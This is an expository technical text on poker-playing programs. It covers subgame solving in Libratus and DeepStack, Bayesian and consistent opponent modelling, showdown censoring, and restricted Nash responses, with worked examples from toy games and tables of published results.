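Max-margin solving ignores how the opponent reached the subgame. When the coin lands heads in Coin Toss, player 1 could sell it for 0.50, but can win only 0 by playing it against the blueprint. Playing heads is therefore a gift of 0.50 to player 2. Player 2 can safely let player 1 win some of this back with heads in order to do better against tails.

Brown and Sandholm's method, reach subgame solving, adds such gifts to the opponent's alternative values. For each hand I that the opponent could hold at the start of the subgame, it defines a reach margin:

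M(I) = V_old(I) − V_new(I) + Σ g(I′, a′).

V_old(I) is the most the opponent could win with that hand in the subgame against the blueprint, and V_new(I) is the most they could win against the new strategy. The sum covers the opponent's decisions on the way to the subgame. At each decision I′, g(I′, a′) is a lower bound on how much the opponent gave up by choosing move a′ instead of the best one. Reach max-margin solving maximizes the smallest of these margins.

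In Coin Toss, the margin for heads rises by 0.50 to 2h − 0.5, while the margin for tails stays at 1.5 − 2h. The margins are equal at h = 1/2, which reduces player 1's best average to 0.25. The result is still short of the ideal because the blueprint overestimates the value of playing with tails. Max-margin solving finds the ideal strategy if the alternatives are instead set to their true equilibrium values, 0.50 for heads and −0.50 for tails.

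The table compares player 1's average results when player 1 makes the best possible reply and when player 1 acts as the blueprint predicts.

| Player 2's method | Guesses heads | Against the best reply | Against the predicted player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, and forfeits 1/4 | +0.50 | +0.06 |
| Unsafe solving | Always | +0.75 | −0.19 |
| Max-margin | 5/8 | +0.38 | −0.09 |
| Reach max-margin | 1/2 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
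| Max-margin with equilibrium values | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Among the methods that recompute the guess, the safer ones win less from a player 1 who too often plays heads instead of selling. If player 2 took the gift as a sign that player 1 often makes this mistake, player 2 would guess heads more often. Reach solving makes player 2 guess heads less often, because a sensible player 1 would have sold heads.

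In their description of Libratus, Brown and Sandholm give the example of an opponent holding the 2 of spades and 7 of hearts. Players consider this the worst starting hand in hold'em, and the opponent should fold it at once. Earlier safe methods still protected against it in later rounds. Reach solving can let the opponent win slightly more with this hand, as long as the gain is smaller than what the opponent lost by not folding.

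### How much the gifts help

Gifts are harder to use when one mistake can lead to many subgames, because the program has to share the gift among them. Suppose a mistake that cost the opponent 0.50 leads to one of two equally likely subgames. If the program solved only one of them, it could let the opponent win 1 more there, since the opponent reaches it only half the time. If it did the same in both, the opponent would win back 1 on average after giving up only 0.50.

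Brown and Sandholm tested the methods on shortened forms of hold'em, where a program could calculate exploitability exactly. The table shows exploitability in big blinds per 100 hands, using the most detailed blueprint for each game.

| Method | Two betting rounds | Three betting rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 4.14 | 34.55 |
| Unsafe solving | 39.68 | 7.93 |
| Resolving | 2.31 | 25.18 |
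| Max-margin | 1.95 | 23.44 |
| Reach max-margin, gifts shared | 1.88 | 23.35 |
| Reach max-margin, gifts scaled up | 1.64 | 17.55 |
| Reach resolving with estimated values | 0.98 | 7.26 |

Reach solving lowered exploitability by only 0.4% to 7% compared with max-margin solving when gifts were divided safely among subgames, across nine combinations of game and blueprint. The two-round game has 1,755 different sets of face-up cards after the first round, so each subgame gets only a tiny part of a gift, and many subgames can't benefit from their part. Multiplying the gifts by 1,755 weakened the safety guarantee but lowered exploitability by 3% to 40%. In one game, though, the best multiplier was about 1,000, and a multiplier of 100,000 gave worse results than ignoring gifts.

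Unsafe solving did surprisingly well in most of these tests, but in the two-round game shown here it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint.

The last row of the table uses estimates of what each hand would earn the opponent in equilibrium, instead of what it could earn against the blueprint. A poor blueprint can still give good estimates. One simplified game, 0.02% of the size of the full one, produced a strategy for player 1 that would lose 11.2 big blinds per 100 hands to a perfect opponent. An equilibrium strategy would lose 3.7, and the equilibrium loss estimated from the simplified game was 3.5. If every estimate is within Δ of the true value, max-margin solving produces a strategy whose exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest achievable by changing the subgames.

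### Bets outside the menu

A blueprint includes only a few bet sizes, but an opponent can bet any amount. Older programs rounded any other bet to the nearest included size, treating $101 as $100, for example. An opponent can exploit this by choosing sizes that the program rounds badly. Nested subgame solving instead adds the actual bet to the game and computes a reply, and repeats this whenever the opponent bets another size that isn't included.

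In the clairvoyance game, for example, suppose player 1 bets 1 but player 2's blueprint covers only checks and bets of 2. By checking or betting 2, player 1 could have earned at most 7/6 with a winning hand and −1/2 with a losing one, so player 2 uses these as the alternative values. They already include whatever player 1 gave up by betting 1. Resolving allows any calling rate at which a bet of 1 earns no more than these values with either hand, which gives the equilibrium range of 1/2 to 2/3. Max-margin solving selects 5/9, the same rate as Ganzfried's observable perfect equilibrium.

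Brown and Sandholm compared rounding with nested solving in a version of hold'em with bets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the pot. One player's blueprint left out the 0.75 size. With rounding, that player's exploitability was 146.5 big blinds per 100 hands, almost twice what a player loses by folding every hand. Nested solving with reach margins reduced it to 11.9. Even unsafe nested solving, which recomputes the game from before the unfamiliar bet so that it has a starting range, reduced it to 14.8.

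### Libratus and DeepStack

Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days in January 2017 and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. In the early rounds of a hand, it followed its blueprint, a strategy computed before play. From the third round on, it recomputed its strategy for the rest of the hand. It also did this in earlier rounds after unfamiliar bets in smaller subgames.

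Libratus also learned from its opponents' bets, but it used them to fill gaps in its own strategy rather than to predict their play. The professionals made many bets of sizes that were missing from its blueprint. A separate part of the program chose which sizes to add based on these bets, then computed equilibrium replies to them. In *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017), Tuomas Sandholm said that Libratus did not learn to exploit its opponents' mistakes because doing so would have made it exploitable itself if they changed strategy.

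The program DeepStack has no complete blueprint. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, describe how it recomputes its strategy every time it has to act. It looks only a few moves ahead and uses neural networks to estimate what each hand is worth after that. Between decisions, it remembers only its own range and one number for each hand the opponent might hold, which limits what the opponent can win with that hand. It updates this record as follows:

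- **After its own move:** it revises its own range with Bayes' rule and replaces the opponent's numbers with those from its latest solution.
- **After a new face-up card:** it removes hands that are no longer possible from its own range and takes new numbers for the opponent from its latest solution.
- **After the opponent's move:** it changes nothing.

DeepStack therefore keeps the same record after an absurd bet as after a sensible bet of the same size. The bet changes the pot size and the available moves, and DeepStack solves the new situation without inferring why the opponent bet.

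The one exception comes at the start of a betting round, when DeepStack has the most possibilities to consider and speeds up the calculation with an estimate of the opponent's range. The estimate comes from its previous solution and assumes that the opponent played according to that solution. When DeepStack acts second, it uses the estimate only to change how often the gadget game deals each hand. The opponent can still stop, so the guarantee holds. When DeepStack acts first, it makes the opponent enter the subgame 90% of the time with a hand drawn from the estimated range. If the opponent has made mistakes and the estimate is wrong, DeepStack can then lose the guarantee.

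DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries in late 2016 and won by 49 big blinds per 100 hands over 44,852 hands. Against the 11 who finished the planned 3,000 hands, it won by 39 after a correction for luck. Spice wrote in December 2017 that DeepStack had yet to face top professionals, so its larger margin doesn't show that it was stronger than Libratus.

Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against a program that had full access to the probabilities of its opponent's actions and searched for profitable bets. That program won more than 300 big blinds per 100 hands from each of four older programs that relied on simplified games, but it lost at least 35 big blinds per 100 hands to DeepStack.

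Neither Libratus nor DeepStack modelled the humans it played. DeepStack's strategy does not change from hand to hand, so it would treat a player's hundredth strange bet the same way as the first. Other programs use opponent models in their search, or carry the value gained from an opponent's mistakes over to later hands.

### Too many solutions to the gadget game

Safe solving has a weakness like the one in Guess-the-Ace, where an equilibrium strategy can include a foolish guess because player 2 never expects to make it. In a gadget game, the opponent may do best by stopping with every hand. The program's strategy inside the subgame then doesn't affect the result, so any strategy that gives the opponent no reason to enter counts as a solution, even though the opponent has already entered in the real hand.

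*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* illustrates this with a version of matching pennies. The opponent secretly chooses heads or tails, and the program gets 1 for naming the same side and 0 for naming the other. It can also forfeit and lose 1. Suppose the blueprint forfeits half the time and names heads otherwise. The blueprint then averages 0 if the opponent chose heads and −0.50 if the opponent chose tails. Resolving can return any strategy that does at least this well against both choices, including the blueprint. Max-margin solving returns a strategy that names heads 3/4 of the time and tails 1/4, which guarantees an average of 0.25. The equilibrium strategy names each side half the time and guarantees 0.50.

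The proposed remedy is a refinement called gadget game sequential equilibrium. It requires the opponent to enter the subgame with at least a tiny probability for every hand, then takes the limit as these probabilities shrink to zero. Forfeiting now lowers the program's expected payoff, so no solution includes it. But if the opponent is equally likely to enter by accident with heads and with tails, any mixture of the two guesses still counts as a solution, even naming heads every time, which guarantees a payoff of only 0.

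This refinement is easier to compute than Farina and Sandholm's one-sided version because the opponent trembles only at the choice between stopping and entering. The researchers recommend making the tremble for each hand proportional to how often the opponent would reach that point with it under the blueprint, with a minimum of 1/1000. Unsafe solving relies on the same range of hands, but here the range only helps choose among strategies that are already safe. A mistaken guess about the opponent can lead to a worse choice among them, but it cannot make the program more exploitable than its blueprint.

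The researchers tested the method on small versions of Goofspiel and liar's dice and on Leduc poker. For each game, they used 25 blueprints from different stages of CFR and 20 random ones. Adding the trembles often lowered exploitability, in some cases by more than half. Resolving benefited more than max-margin solving, and in Leduc poker the trembles moved it ahead of max-margin solving. Resolving with blueprint-based trembles performed about as well as unsafe solving when the blueprint was poor, and it avoided the losses that unsafe solving suffered when the blueprint was good. Adding trembles meant the calculation needed more iterations to converge, but stopping early was no worse than leaving them out.

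In matches of larger versions of Goofspiel and liar's dice, resolving with blueprint-based trembles did consistently well. Unsafe solving and max-margin solving each did well in one game and poorly in the other. The researchers left Texas hold'em to future work.

The blueprint is least helpful after a move it never makes, such as a bet of 1 in the clairvoyance game. The minimum probability of 1/1000 then applies to both hands, so player 2 calls 2/3 of the time, as with Farina and Sandholm's equal trembles.

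## How can a player learn an opponent's strategy from past hands?

To learn from past hands, a player needs an opponent model, which is an estimate of the strategy that a particular opponent is playing. The standard way to build one is Bayesian. The player starts with a prior, which gives each possible strategy a probability before the first hand. After each hand, the player multiplies that probability by the strategy's likelihood, which is the chance that an opponent using it would have produced what the player saw:

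P(strategy | hands) ∝ P(strategy) × P(hand 1 | strategy) × P(hand 2 | strategy) × …

Dividing each result by their sum gives the posterior, the updated set of probabilities.

Southey and colleagues work out the likelihood of a played poker hand given an opponent's strategy. If both players show their cards, the likelihood is proportional to the product of the probabilities that the strategy gives to the opponent's moves with those cards. The probabilities of the deal and the player's own moves don't depend on the opponent's strategy, so they cancel out when the player compares strategies. If someone folds, the opponent's cards stay hidden, so the player adds up this product over every set of cards the opponent could have held.

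The posterior usually covers many strategies, but the player can only choose one reply. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove that a reply earns the same on average against the whole posterior as against its mean, the probability-weighted average of those strategies. The player can therefore maximize expected winnings by playing a best response to the mean.

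### Three possible opponents

Suppose player 2 in the clairvoyance game believes a new opponent has a 10% chance of being the over-bluffer, an 80% chance of being the equilibrium player and a 10% chance of being the non-bluffer. Always calling gains 1/3 per hand against the over-bluffer and loses 2/3 against the non-bluffer, so at first it loses an average of about 0.03 per hand relative to equilibrium. The table shows how one observation changes this.

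| What player 2 has seen | Over-bluffer | Equilibrium player | Non-bluffer | Gain from always calling | Gain from always folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 80% | 10% | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| A bet of 2, cards hidden | 12% | 82% | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| A bluff at showdown | 16% | 84% | 0% | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| A check with a losing hand | 0% | 73% | 27% | −0.18 | +0.09 |

To get the third row, player 2 multiplies each type's prior probability by how often that type bluffs with a losing hand. The products are 0.1 × 1, 0.8 × 2/3 and 0.1 × 0, which sum to 0.633. The probability that the opponent is an over-bluffer is now 0.1/0.633, or about 16%, and always calling gains a third of that, about 0.05 per hand. The opponent is still most likely an equilibrium player, but calling costs nothing against that type, and player 2 has ruled out the type that never bluffs, the only one against which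 calling loses.

A winning hand at showdown doesn't change the probability of each opponent type, because all three types bet every winning hand. A single bet with no cards shown is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates. After ten consecutive bets of 2 with no cards shown, the chance that the opponent is an over-bluffer is about 44%.

Player 2 soon gets useful evidence. The first check rules out the over-bluffer, so always folding carries no risk. The first bluff seen at showdown rules out the non-bluffer, which makes always calling safe instead. If player 2 calls one bet in three while waiting, one of these events happens after an average of 2 hands against the non-bluffer, 3.6 against the equilibrium player and 6 against the over-bluffer.

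If every opponent were one of these types and never changed, player 2 would therefore need to be cautious for only a few hands. Staying cautious longer is justified only if the prior is wrong or the opponent may change.

A player who starts with a wrong prior may never correct it. Suppose the opponent bluffs with one third of losing hands, a strategy player 2 had not considered. After seeing one bluff at showdown, player 2 expects to gain 0.05 per hand by always calling, but actually loses 1/3. The next check rules out the over-bluffer, and player 2 becomes certain that the opponent is an equilibrium player. Player 2 will then never discover that always folding would gain 1/6 per hand.

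Suppose that an opponent shows one bluff and then stops bluffing. After seeing the bluff, Player 2 assigns zero probability to the opponent being a non-bluffer, and no later hands can raise it. Always calling then loses 2/3 per hand. Player 2 could avoid this certainty by allowing a small chance that the opponent changes type between hands, and Southey and colleagues suggest such priors for future work. But these priors would not predict when an opponent who bluffs as bait will switch.

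Ganzfried and Sun point out that an opponent can also change strategy without planning to deceive anyone. A player dealt poor cards for an hour may look very cautious, realise this and start bluffing more.

### Cards that stay hidden

Folds can mislead a player who counts what an opponent does with each kind of hand, a method that seems simpler than using Bayes' rule. Suppose player 1 plays an equilibrium strategy and holds 90 losing hands, checking 30 and bluffing with 60. Player 2 sees the cards after all 30 checks, but calls only 20 of the bluffs and never sees the other 40. Of the 50 losing hands that player 2 sees, 20 are bluffs, so the bluffing rate appears to be 40% when it is 67%.

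Player 2 might conclude that this opponent bluffs too little and start folding to every bet. Player 2 would then see no more bluffs but still see checks, so the apparent bluffing rate would fall towards zero.

Southey and colleagues found a similar problem in Vexbot, an earlier poker program that relied on observed frequencies. Vexbot could end up predicting that its opponent always had a winning hand. It would then fold, so it never observed the cards that would have corrected the prediction.

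Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, gives the general formula. As the number of hands grows, the count approaches

true rate × P(cards shown | this move) / P(cards shown).

In the example, this is 2/3 × (1/3)/(5/9), or 40%. More hands only make player 2 more confident in the wrong figure.

Player 2 calls one bet in three whatever player 1 holds, so player 2 can correct the count here by counting each bluff seen at showdown three times. With Bayes' rule, player 2 can also learn from bets where player 1's cards stay hidden. An opponent who bets in five hands out of six can't have a winning hand every time, so player 2 can infer that some of the bets are bluffs without seeing a bluff.

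In larger games, the betting alone may not reveal an opponent's strategy. Guo describes "public twins", two opponents who fold and call equally often but with different hands. One may fold mostly weak hands, while the other folds more of the strong ones. A player whose own strategy doesn't bring enough of those hands to a showdown can't tell the two opponents apart, however long the match.

Guo's remedy is to check or call to the end of selected hands to see the opponent's cards, within a limit on the chips this could lose. In a simulated last betting round, evidence from the betting alone never justified expecting a better result than the equilibrium strategy guarantees, which is a loss of 0.065 chips per hand with an ante of 1. With the extra showdowns, the result the program could count on rose to a gain of 0.684 chips per hand after 100,000 hands and 0.794 after ten million. The most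 it could have won within the limit was 0.815. After only 3,000 hands, the method had identified the opponent as unusual in all 100 trials and raised no false alarms in another 100.

Some tests of poker programs avoid the problem by revealing all the cards after each hand. In *Game Arena* (2026), language models play each other for 20,000 hands per pairing and receive a text record of every previous hand. It shows both players' cards even when one of them folded, which makes it easier to learn an opponent's strategy than in ordinary poker.

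### Learning within a short match

Southey and colleagues tested Bayesian models in matches of 200 hands. One of their games was Leduc hold'em with a six-card deck. Their prior treated each information set separately and started from equal chances of folding, calling and raising. At the start of each match, the program drew 1,000 possible strategies from this prior, and it then used the hands to revise their probabilities. The researchers compared three ways to respond:

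- **Bayesian best response:** reply to all 1,000 strategies, weighted by their probabilities.
- **Maximum a posteriori response:** reply only to the most probable strategy.
- **Thompson's response:** pick one strategy at random according to the probabilities and reply to that.

All three did well against opponents drawn from the same prior, and the last two reached a steady win rate within about ten hands. These conditions were close to ideal for a Bayesian player because the prior was correct.

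Against an equilibrium player, one of the 1,000 strategies dominated the posterior in fewer than 20 hands. A random sample is very unlikely to contain an equilibrium strategy, so the program soon became almost certain of the wrong strategy.

A prior that treats information sets separately also prevents the program from generalizing from one information set to another. If an opponent plays a queen badly in one situation, the program predicts the same error in that situation in later hands, but learns nothing about how the opponent plays a king.

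In full-size Texas hold'em, a player who doesn't generalise from one mistake to others can learn very little from past hands, because they will almost never face the same information set twice. Southey and colleagues therefore used an expert's model with ten adjustable numbers, including how often the opponent bluffs and folds relative to equilibrium. In this model, one excessive bluff raises the expected rate of bluffing in other situations.

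Even with the better prior, the Bayesian program won only slightly more than Vexbot over 200 hands of Texas hold'em. Southey and colleagues suggest that so few hands may not provide enough information in a game of that size.

*Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) studied short matches in Kuhn's three-card game. Once the obviously bad moves are removed, the second player chooses only how often to bluff with the jack and how often to call with the queen. The researchers chose six fixed opponents, each with a different best response. Their program, as the first player, explored for a set number of hands, then stopped learning and played a best response to its estimate of the opponent's strategy.

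The program needed about 200 hands of exploration to come close to the maximum win rate against a typical opponent, and several hundred against most of the others. A rival method, which compared the results of seven complete strategies without modelling the opponent, had not come close after 900 hands.

But a rough model was already useful. Switching after about 50 hands gave close to the best total result against all six opponents in matches of 100, 200 and 400 hands.

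Hoehn and colleagues also varied the prior. A weak prior counted as two imaginary observations of each decision and a strong one as 20. The weak priors did better even when they started from a poor guess, because real observations soon outweighed them. The program did worst with a strong prior centred on the wrong strategy.

Some equilibrium strategies were better than others for learning about an opponent. In Kuhn's game, the first player can bet with the king at any rate from 0% to 100% and stay in equilibrium, as long as they adjust their other choices to match. An equilibrium player who always bets the king also calls with the queen two thirds of the time, compared with one third for a player who never bets it. Strategies that bet the king more than 70% of the time revealed more about the opponent while guaranteeing the same minimum expected payoff. A player who has seen no mistakes yet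 can therefore choose an equilibrium strategy based on how much it will reveal about the opponent.

### Starting from equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, avoid the need for an expert's prior by first assuming that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. For each betting situation, their program adds five imaginary hands of equilibrium play to the real observations:

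estimated rate = (5 × equilibrium rate + times observed) / (5 + number of observations).

Suppose an equilibrium player raises half the time in some situation, and the opponent has raised in 3 out of 10 hands. If the equilibrium rate is given the weight of five hands, the opponent's estimated raising rate is (2.5 + 3)/15, or about 37%. After 30 raises in 100 hands, the estimate is about 31%.

The program tracks only the betting, so it must guess which hands the opponent is raising with. If the opponent raises 30% of the time instead of 50%, the program assumes they have stopped raising with the weakest hands. This assumption is cautious because it treats the opponent's strategy as fairly sensible.

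In limit hold'em matches of 3,000 hands, the program played an equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands. It then played a best response to its model of the opponent, which it updated every 50 hands. The table compares its win rate with that of a near-equilibrium program, in small bets (the fixed bet in the first two rounds) per hand.

| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Adaptive program |
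|---|---|---|
| Chooses moves at random | 0.85 | 1.77 |
| Always folds | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Always calls | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Always raises | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| GUS2 (2008 competition) | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Dr. Sahbak (2008 competition) | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| Tommybot (2009 competition) | 0.55 | 1.05 |

The adaptive program won more from every opponent, but Ganzfried and Sandholm chose weak ones. The last three had the worst results in their competitions.

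The program's win rate fell at first when it began to adapt to GUS2 and to the player who always raises. In the 1,006th hand against the player who always raises, the program held a very weak hand in the last betting round. It had data showing that this opponent raised with all sorts of cards, but little data on how the opponent responded to raises in that round. Its model of the opponent therefore defaulted to equilibrium play, in which weak hands fold. The program raised as a bluff, the opponent kept raising, and the program lost a lot of money.

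The program had made a new form of the slip assumption when it predicted that an opponent with extreme habits in familiar situations would play soundly in an unfamiliar one. A prior that linked play across these situations would have predicted more raising.

### Models that never reach the truth

If an opponent's strategy never changes, a good model should get closer to it as the player observes more hands. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls this property consistency and shows that the usual implementation of Bayesian best response lacks it.

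The problem comes from drawing a limited sample of strategies in advance. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors throws rock 80% of the time, but no strategy in the sample throws it more than 50% of the time. No weighted average of those strategies can reach 80%, however many throws the program records.

A less obvious failure can happen even if the sample's average is exactly right. Suppose the opponent throws at random, and the program considers three strategies.

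| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

An equal mixture of the three strategies matches the opponent exactly, but the program uses Bayes' rule to estimate which one produced the entire match. The last column gives the likelihood of one rock, one paper and one scissors under each strategy. As throws accumulate in similar proportions, A's slightly higher likelihood compounds until its probability approaches 100%. The program then throws scissors every time, even though the opponent has no weakness.

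Player 2 made the same error in the clairvoyance game against the opponent who bluffed with one third of losing hands. Player 2 became certain that this opponent was the equilibrium player, although an equal mixture of the equilibrium player and the non-bluffer has exactly that bluffing rate.

Ganzfried proposes searching over all possible strategies instead of a sample. The program finds the probabilities y that maximise

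Σ (αᵣ − 1) log yᵣ + Σ log(Σ qᵣyᵣ).

Here yᵣ is the probability that the opponent plays the sequence of moves r when the cards allow it. The first sum represents the prior, and αᵣ sets its strength. The second sum has one term for each past hand, with an inner sum over every sequence that fits what the player saw, weighted by the probability q of the cards. A hand with hidden cards has more terms in its inner sum. The function is concave, so a standard search can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

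Ganzfried tested this method in Kuhn's game by playing 3,000 hands against each of 100 opponents drawn at random from the prior. The older methods used samples of ten strategies. The table gives the first player's average result per hand at the end of the match.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 0.576 |
| Ganzfried's method | 0.573 |
| Bayesian best response | 0.557 |
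| Thompson's response | 0.547 |
| Maximum a posteriori response | 0.537 |
| Best equilibrium strategy for each opponent | 0.173 |

The new method overtook the others within the first hundred hands. The older methods did not converge, but this reduced their winnings only a little here, and even the worst of them won three times as much as the best equilibrium strategy.

Ganzfried's guarantee requires the player to keep using strategies that together reveal everything about how the opponent plays. A best response to the current model of the opponent may not reveal enough. If the model wrongly predicts that a bluff would fail, the player stops bluffing and may never discover the error.

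Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, reduce what the player has to learn. Opponent strategies that produce the same observations whatever the player does also have the same best responses, so the player does not need to tell them apart.

They offer two methods. One keeps a library of known styles but estimates the mixture that best fits the data, which fixes the problem in the rock-paper-scissors example. The other needs no library and saves time by estimating only the decisions the opponent might have faced in the hands so far. When the learner acted first, this second method ran 269 times faster on average than Ganzfried's, with similar results.

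To score each method, the researchers measured how much it lost compared with a perfect best response, then divided that by the same loss for a player who assumes the opponent moves at random. In Leduc poker, the mixture method's score fell below 0.01 within 110 hands if some mixture of the strategies in the library matched the opponent. Against opponents that no mixture matched, the method without a library averaged 0.49 and Ganzfried's averaged 0.54. The other methods averaged between 1.6 and 3.9, so using a bad library was worse than assuming random play.

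### Programs that learn to adapt

Two programs from 2026 learn to adapt by playing many different opponents in training. Both use a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to process information from past hands. During a match, only the network's input changes, so the program needs no explicit prior.

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trains a program in two stages. The program first learns to predict opponents' moves while playing an equilibrium strategy. It then learns to shift towards a best response, going further against opponents with larger weaknesses. Its input includes how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation.

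The researchers tested it in Leduc hold'em against 12 new opponents, made the same way as the training opponents. They created each one by taking an equilibrium strategy and shifting its probabilities, for example towards calling, but only where the strategy already mixed moves. These opponents therefore made mostly frequency mistakes, and a fixed equilibrium strategy roughly broke even against all of them.

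StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy and came out ahead against 8 of the 12 opponents. Most of this gain came from one extremely aggressive opponent, against which it gained 0.821, while its average gain against the other 11 was about 0.04. It did 0.050 worse than the equilibrium strategy against an equilibrium player, and 0.171 worse against an opponent who called slightly too often. Caen and colleagues think it bluffed too much against that opponent, which is the wrong response to someone who rarely folds.

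AlphaExploitem, the program by Murgoci and colleagues, uses a full record of previous hands instead of summary statistics. One part of the network summarises each hand, and another looks for patterns across the summaries. The researchers tested it in Leduc hold'em against 8 playing styles from its training and 12 new ones. They also ran it with the record hidden to measure how much the record helped. The table shows average winnings in big blinds per hand.

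| | Familiar opponents | Unfamiliar opponents |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| AlphaExploitem without past hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Without past hands, the program did no better than an equilibrium strategy against unfamiliar opponents. Past hands more than doubled its winnings, to about 60% of what a perfect best response would have won. It nearly broke even against an equilibrium player.

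AlphaExploitem's results look much better than StratFormer's, but its opponents were cruder. Many made obvious action mistakes, such as folding almost every hand, which is why even the equilibrium strategy won so much from them.

All of StratFormer's test opponents kept the same strategy throughout, as did all but one of AlphaExploitem's. That one, in Kuhn poker, switched between wild betting and constant folding every 50 hands, regardless of what AlphaExploitem did. Neither program has been tested against an opponent who plays badly on purpose and then changes strategy once the program adapts.

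## How can a player act on a suspected weakness and limit the loss if wrong?

A player who isn't sure of an opponent model can depart partway from equilibrium. The simplest method is to flip a biased coin before each hand, then play a best response to the model on heads and an equilibrium strategy on tails. But on heads the player makes every adjustment in the best response, even though some win much more than others for the same risk.

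Suppose player 2 in the clairvoyance game suspects that player 1 is a timid bluffer, who bets 2 with every winning hand and 1 with every losing hand. The best response is to call every bet of 1 and fold to every bet of 2. The table compares this response with more cautious strategies. Gains are per hand, relative to the value of the game.

| Player 2's strategy | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
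|---|---|---|
| Call 2/3 of bets of 1 and 1/3 of bets of 2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Call every bet of 1 and 1/3 of bets of 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Call every bet of 1 and no bets of 2 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| Coin flip: third row in 1/4 of hands, first row in the rest | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The first row is an equilibrium strategy. Calling every bet of 1 adds 1/3 to the gain and only 1/6 to the exploitability. Folding to every bet of 2 adds another 1/3 to the gain but 1/2 to the exploitability. With the coin flip, player 2 makes both adjustments some of the time, so gains less than in the second row for the same exploitability.

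### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a method that finds the better adjustments automatically. It takes a model of the opponent, built from past hands for example, and solves a modified game. Before each hand, a random draw determines whether the opponent must follow the model (with probability p) or may play freely (with probability 1 − p), and the player never learns the result. The player's strategy in an equilibrium of this game is called a restricted Nash response.

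When free, the opponent does whatever hurts the player most. The player is therefore maximising

p × (gain against the model) − (1 − p) × (exploitability).

Against the timid bluffer, this formula selects the first row of the table when p is below 1/3, the second when p is between 1/3 and 3/5, and the third when p is above 3/5. Even a tiny p is useful because it selects the equilibrium strategy that does best against the suspected opponent. Equilibrium refinements also use trembles to select among equilibria, but here the player chooses the trembles to match a particular suspicion.

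Against the over-bluffer, who bets 2 with every hand, each extra call of a bet of 2 gains player 2 half as much as it adds to player 2's exploitability. The restricted Nash response is therefore the equilibrium strategy when p is below 2/3 and "always call" when p is above 2/3, with no such middle course between them.

The player sets p according to how much they trust the model. Johanson and colleagues give the example of a program whose designer has released a new version. If the player expects the new version to play 75% of hands exactly like the old one, p is 0.75. But the method assumes that the opponent plays as harmfully as possible whenever the model fails. A player who thinks the model has a 50% chance of being right, and that the opponent is otherwise an ordinary player with other weaknesses, could therefore reasonably choose a p above 0.5.

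Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response. If one did, it would also do at least as well in the worst case when the opponent played freely, so it would outperform the restricted Nash response in the modified game. That is impossible because the restricted Nash response is already the best reply there.

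### Results in limit hold'em

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on seven programs for two-player limit hold'em. For each program, they used a simplified version of the game to compute a best response to a model of the program and a restricted Nash response with an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. They then played each response in the full game against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program. The table shows winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand for five of the seven.

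| Modelled program | Near-equilibrium program's winnings from it | Restricted response: against it | Restricted response: average against all eight | Best response: against it | Best response: average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 78 | 2,170 | −142 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 46 | 1,048 | −148 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 57 | 330 | −14 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 43 | 137 | −129 |
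| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 54 | 33 | 2 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 against the same eight opponents, so the restricted responses did about as well overall and much better against the program they were designed for. The best responses won more from their targets but did badly against other programs. The best response to A60 lost to all seven other programs. Its loss to one of them was 701, nearly as much as the 750 a player loses by folding every hand.

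Even a small error in the opponent model can reduce winnings substantially. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30% less than the best response to S1239. The restricted responses relied on weaknesses that both programs shared, and the corresponding drop was from 111 to 105.

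Johanson and colleagues also varied p and found that giving up a little of the winnings against the model could greatly reduce exploitability. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) later measured this trade-off in Leduc hold'em against an opponent who called far too often. At p = 0.5, the response earned 46% as much as a best response would and was 6% as exploitable.

In a more realistic test, an adaptive program chose among responses to four known programs during matches of 1,000 hands. Against two unfamiliar programs from a poker competition, it won more than the near-equilibrium program when it chose among restricted responses, but did poorly when it chose among best responses.

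### Trusting the model only where there are data

Johanson and colleagues typically used five million observed hands to build each model. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) found that restricted Nash response can fail when a player has much less data. Their test opponent was similar to Orange, an overly aggressive program from a competition against human players. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the response more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent.

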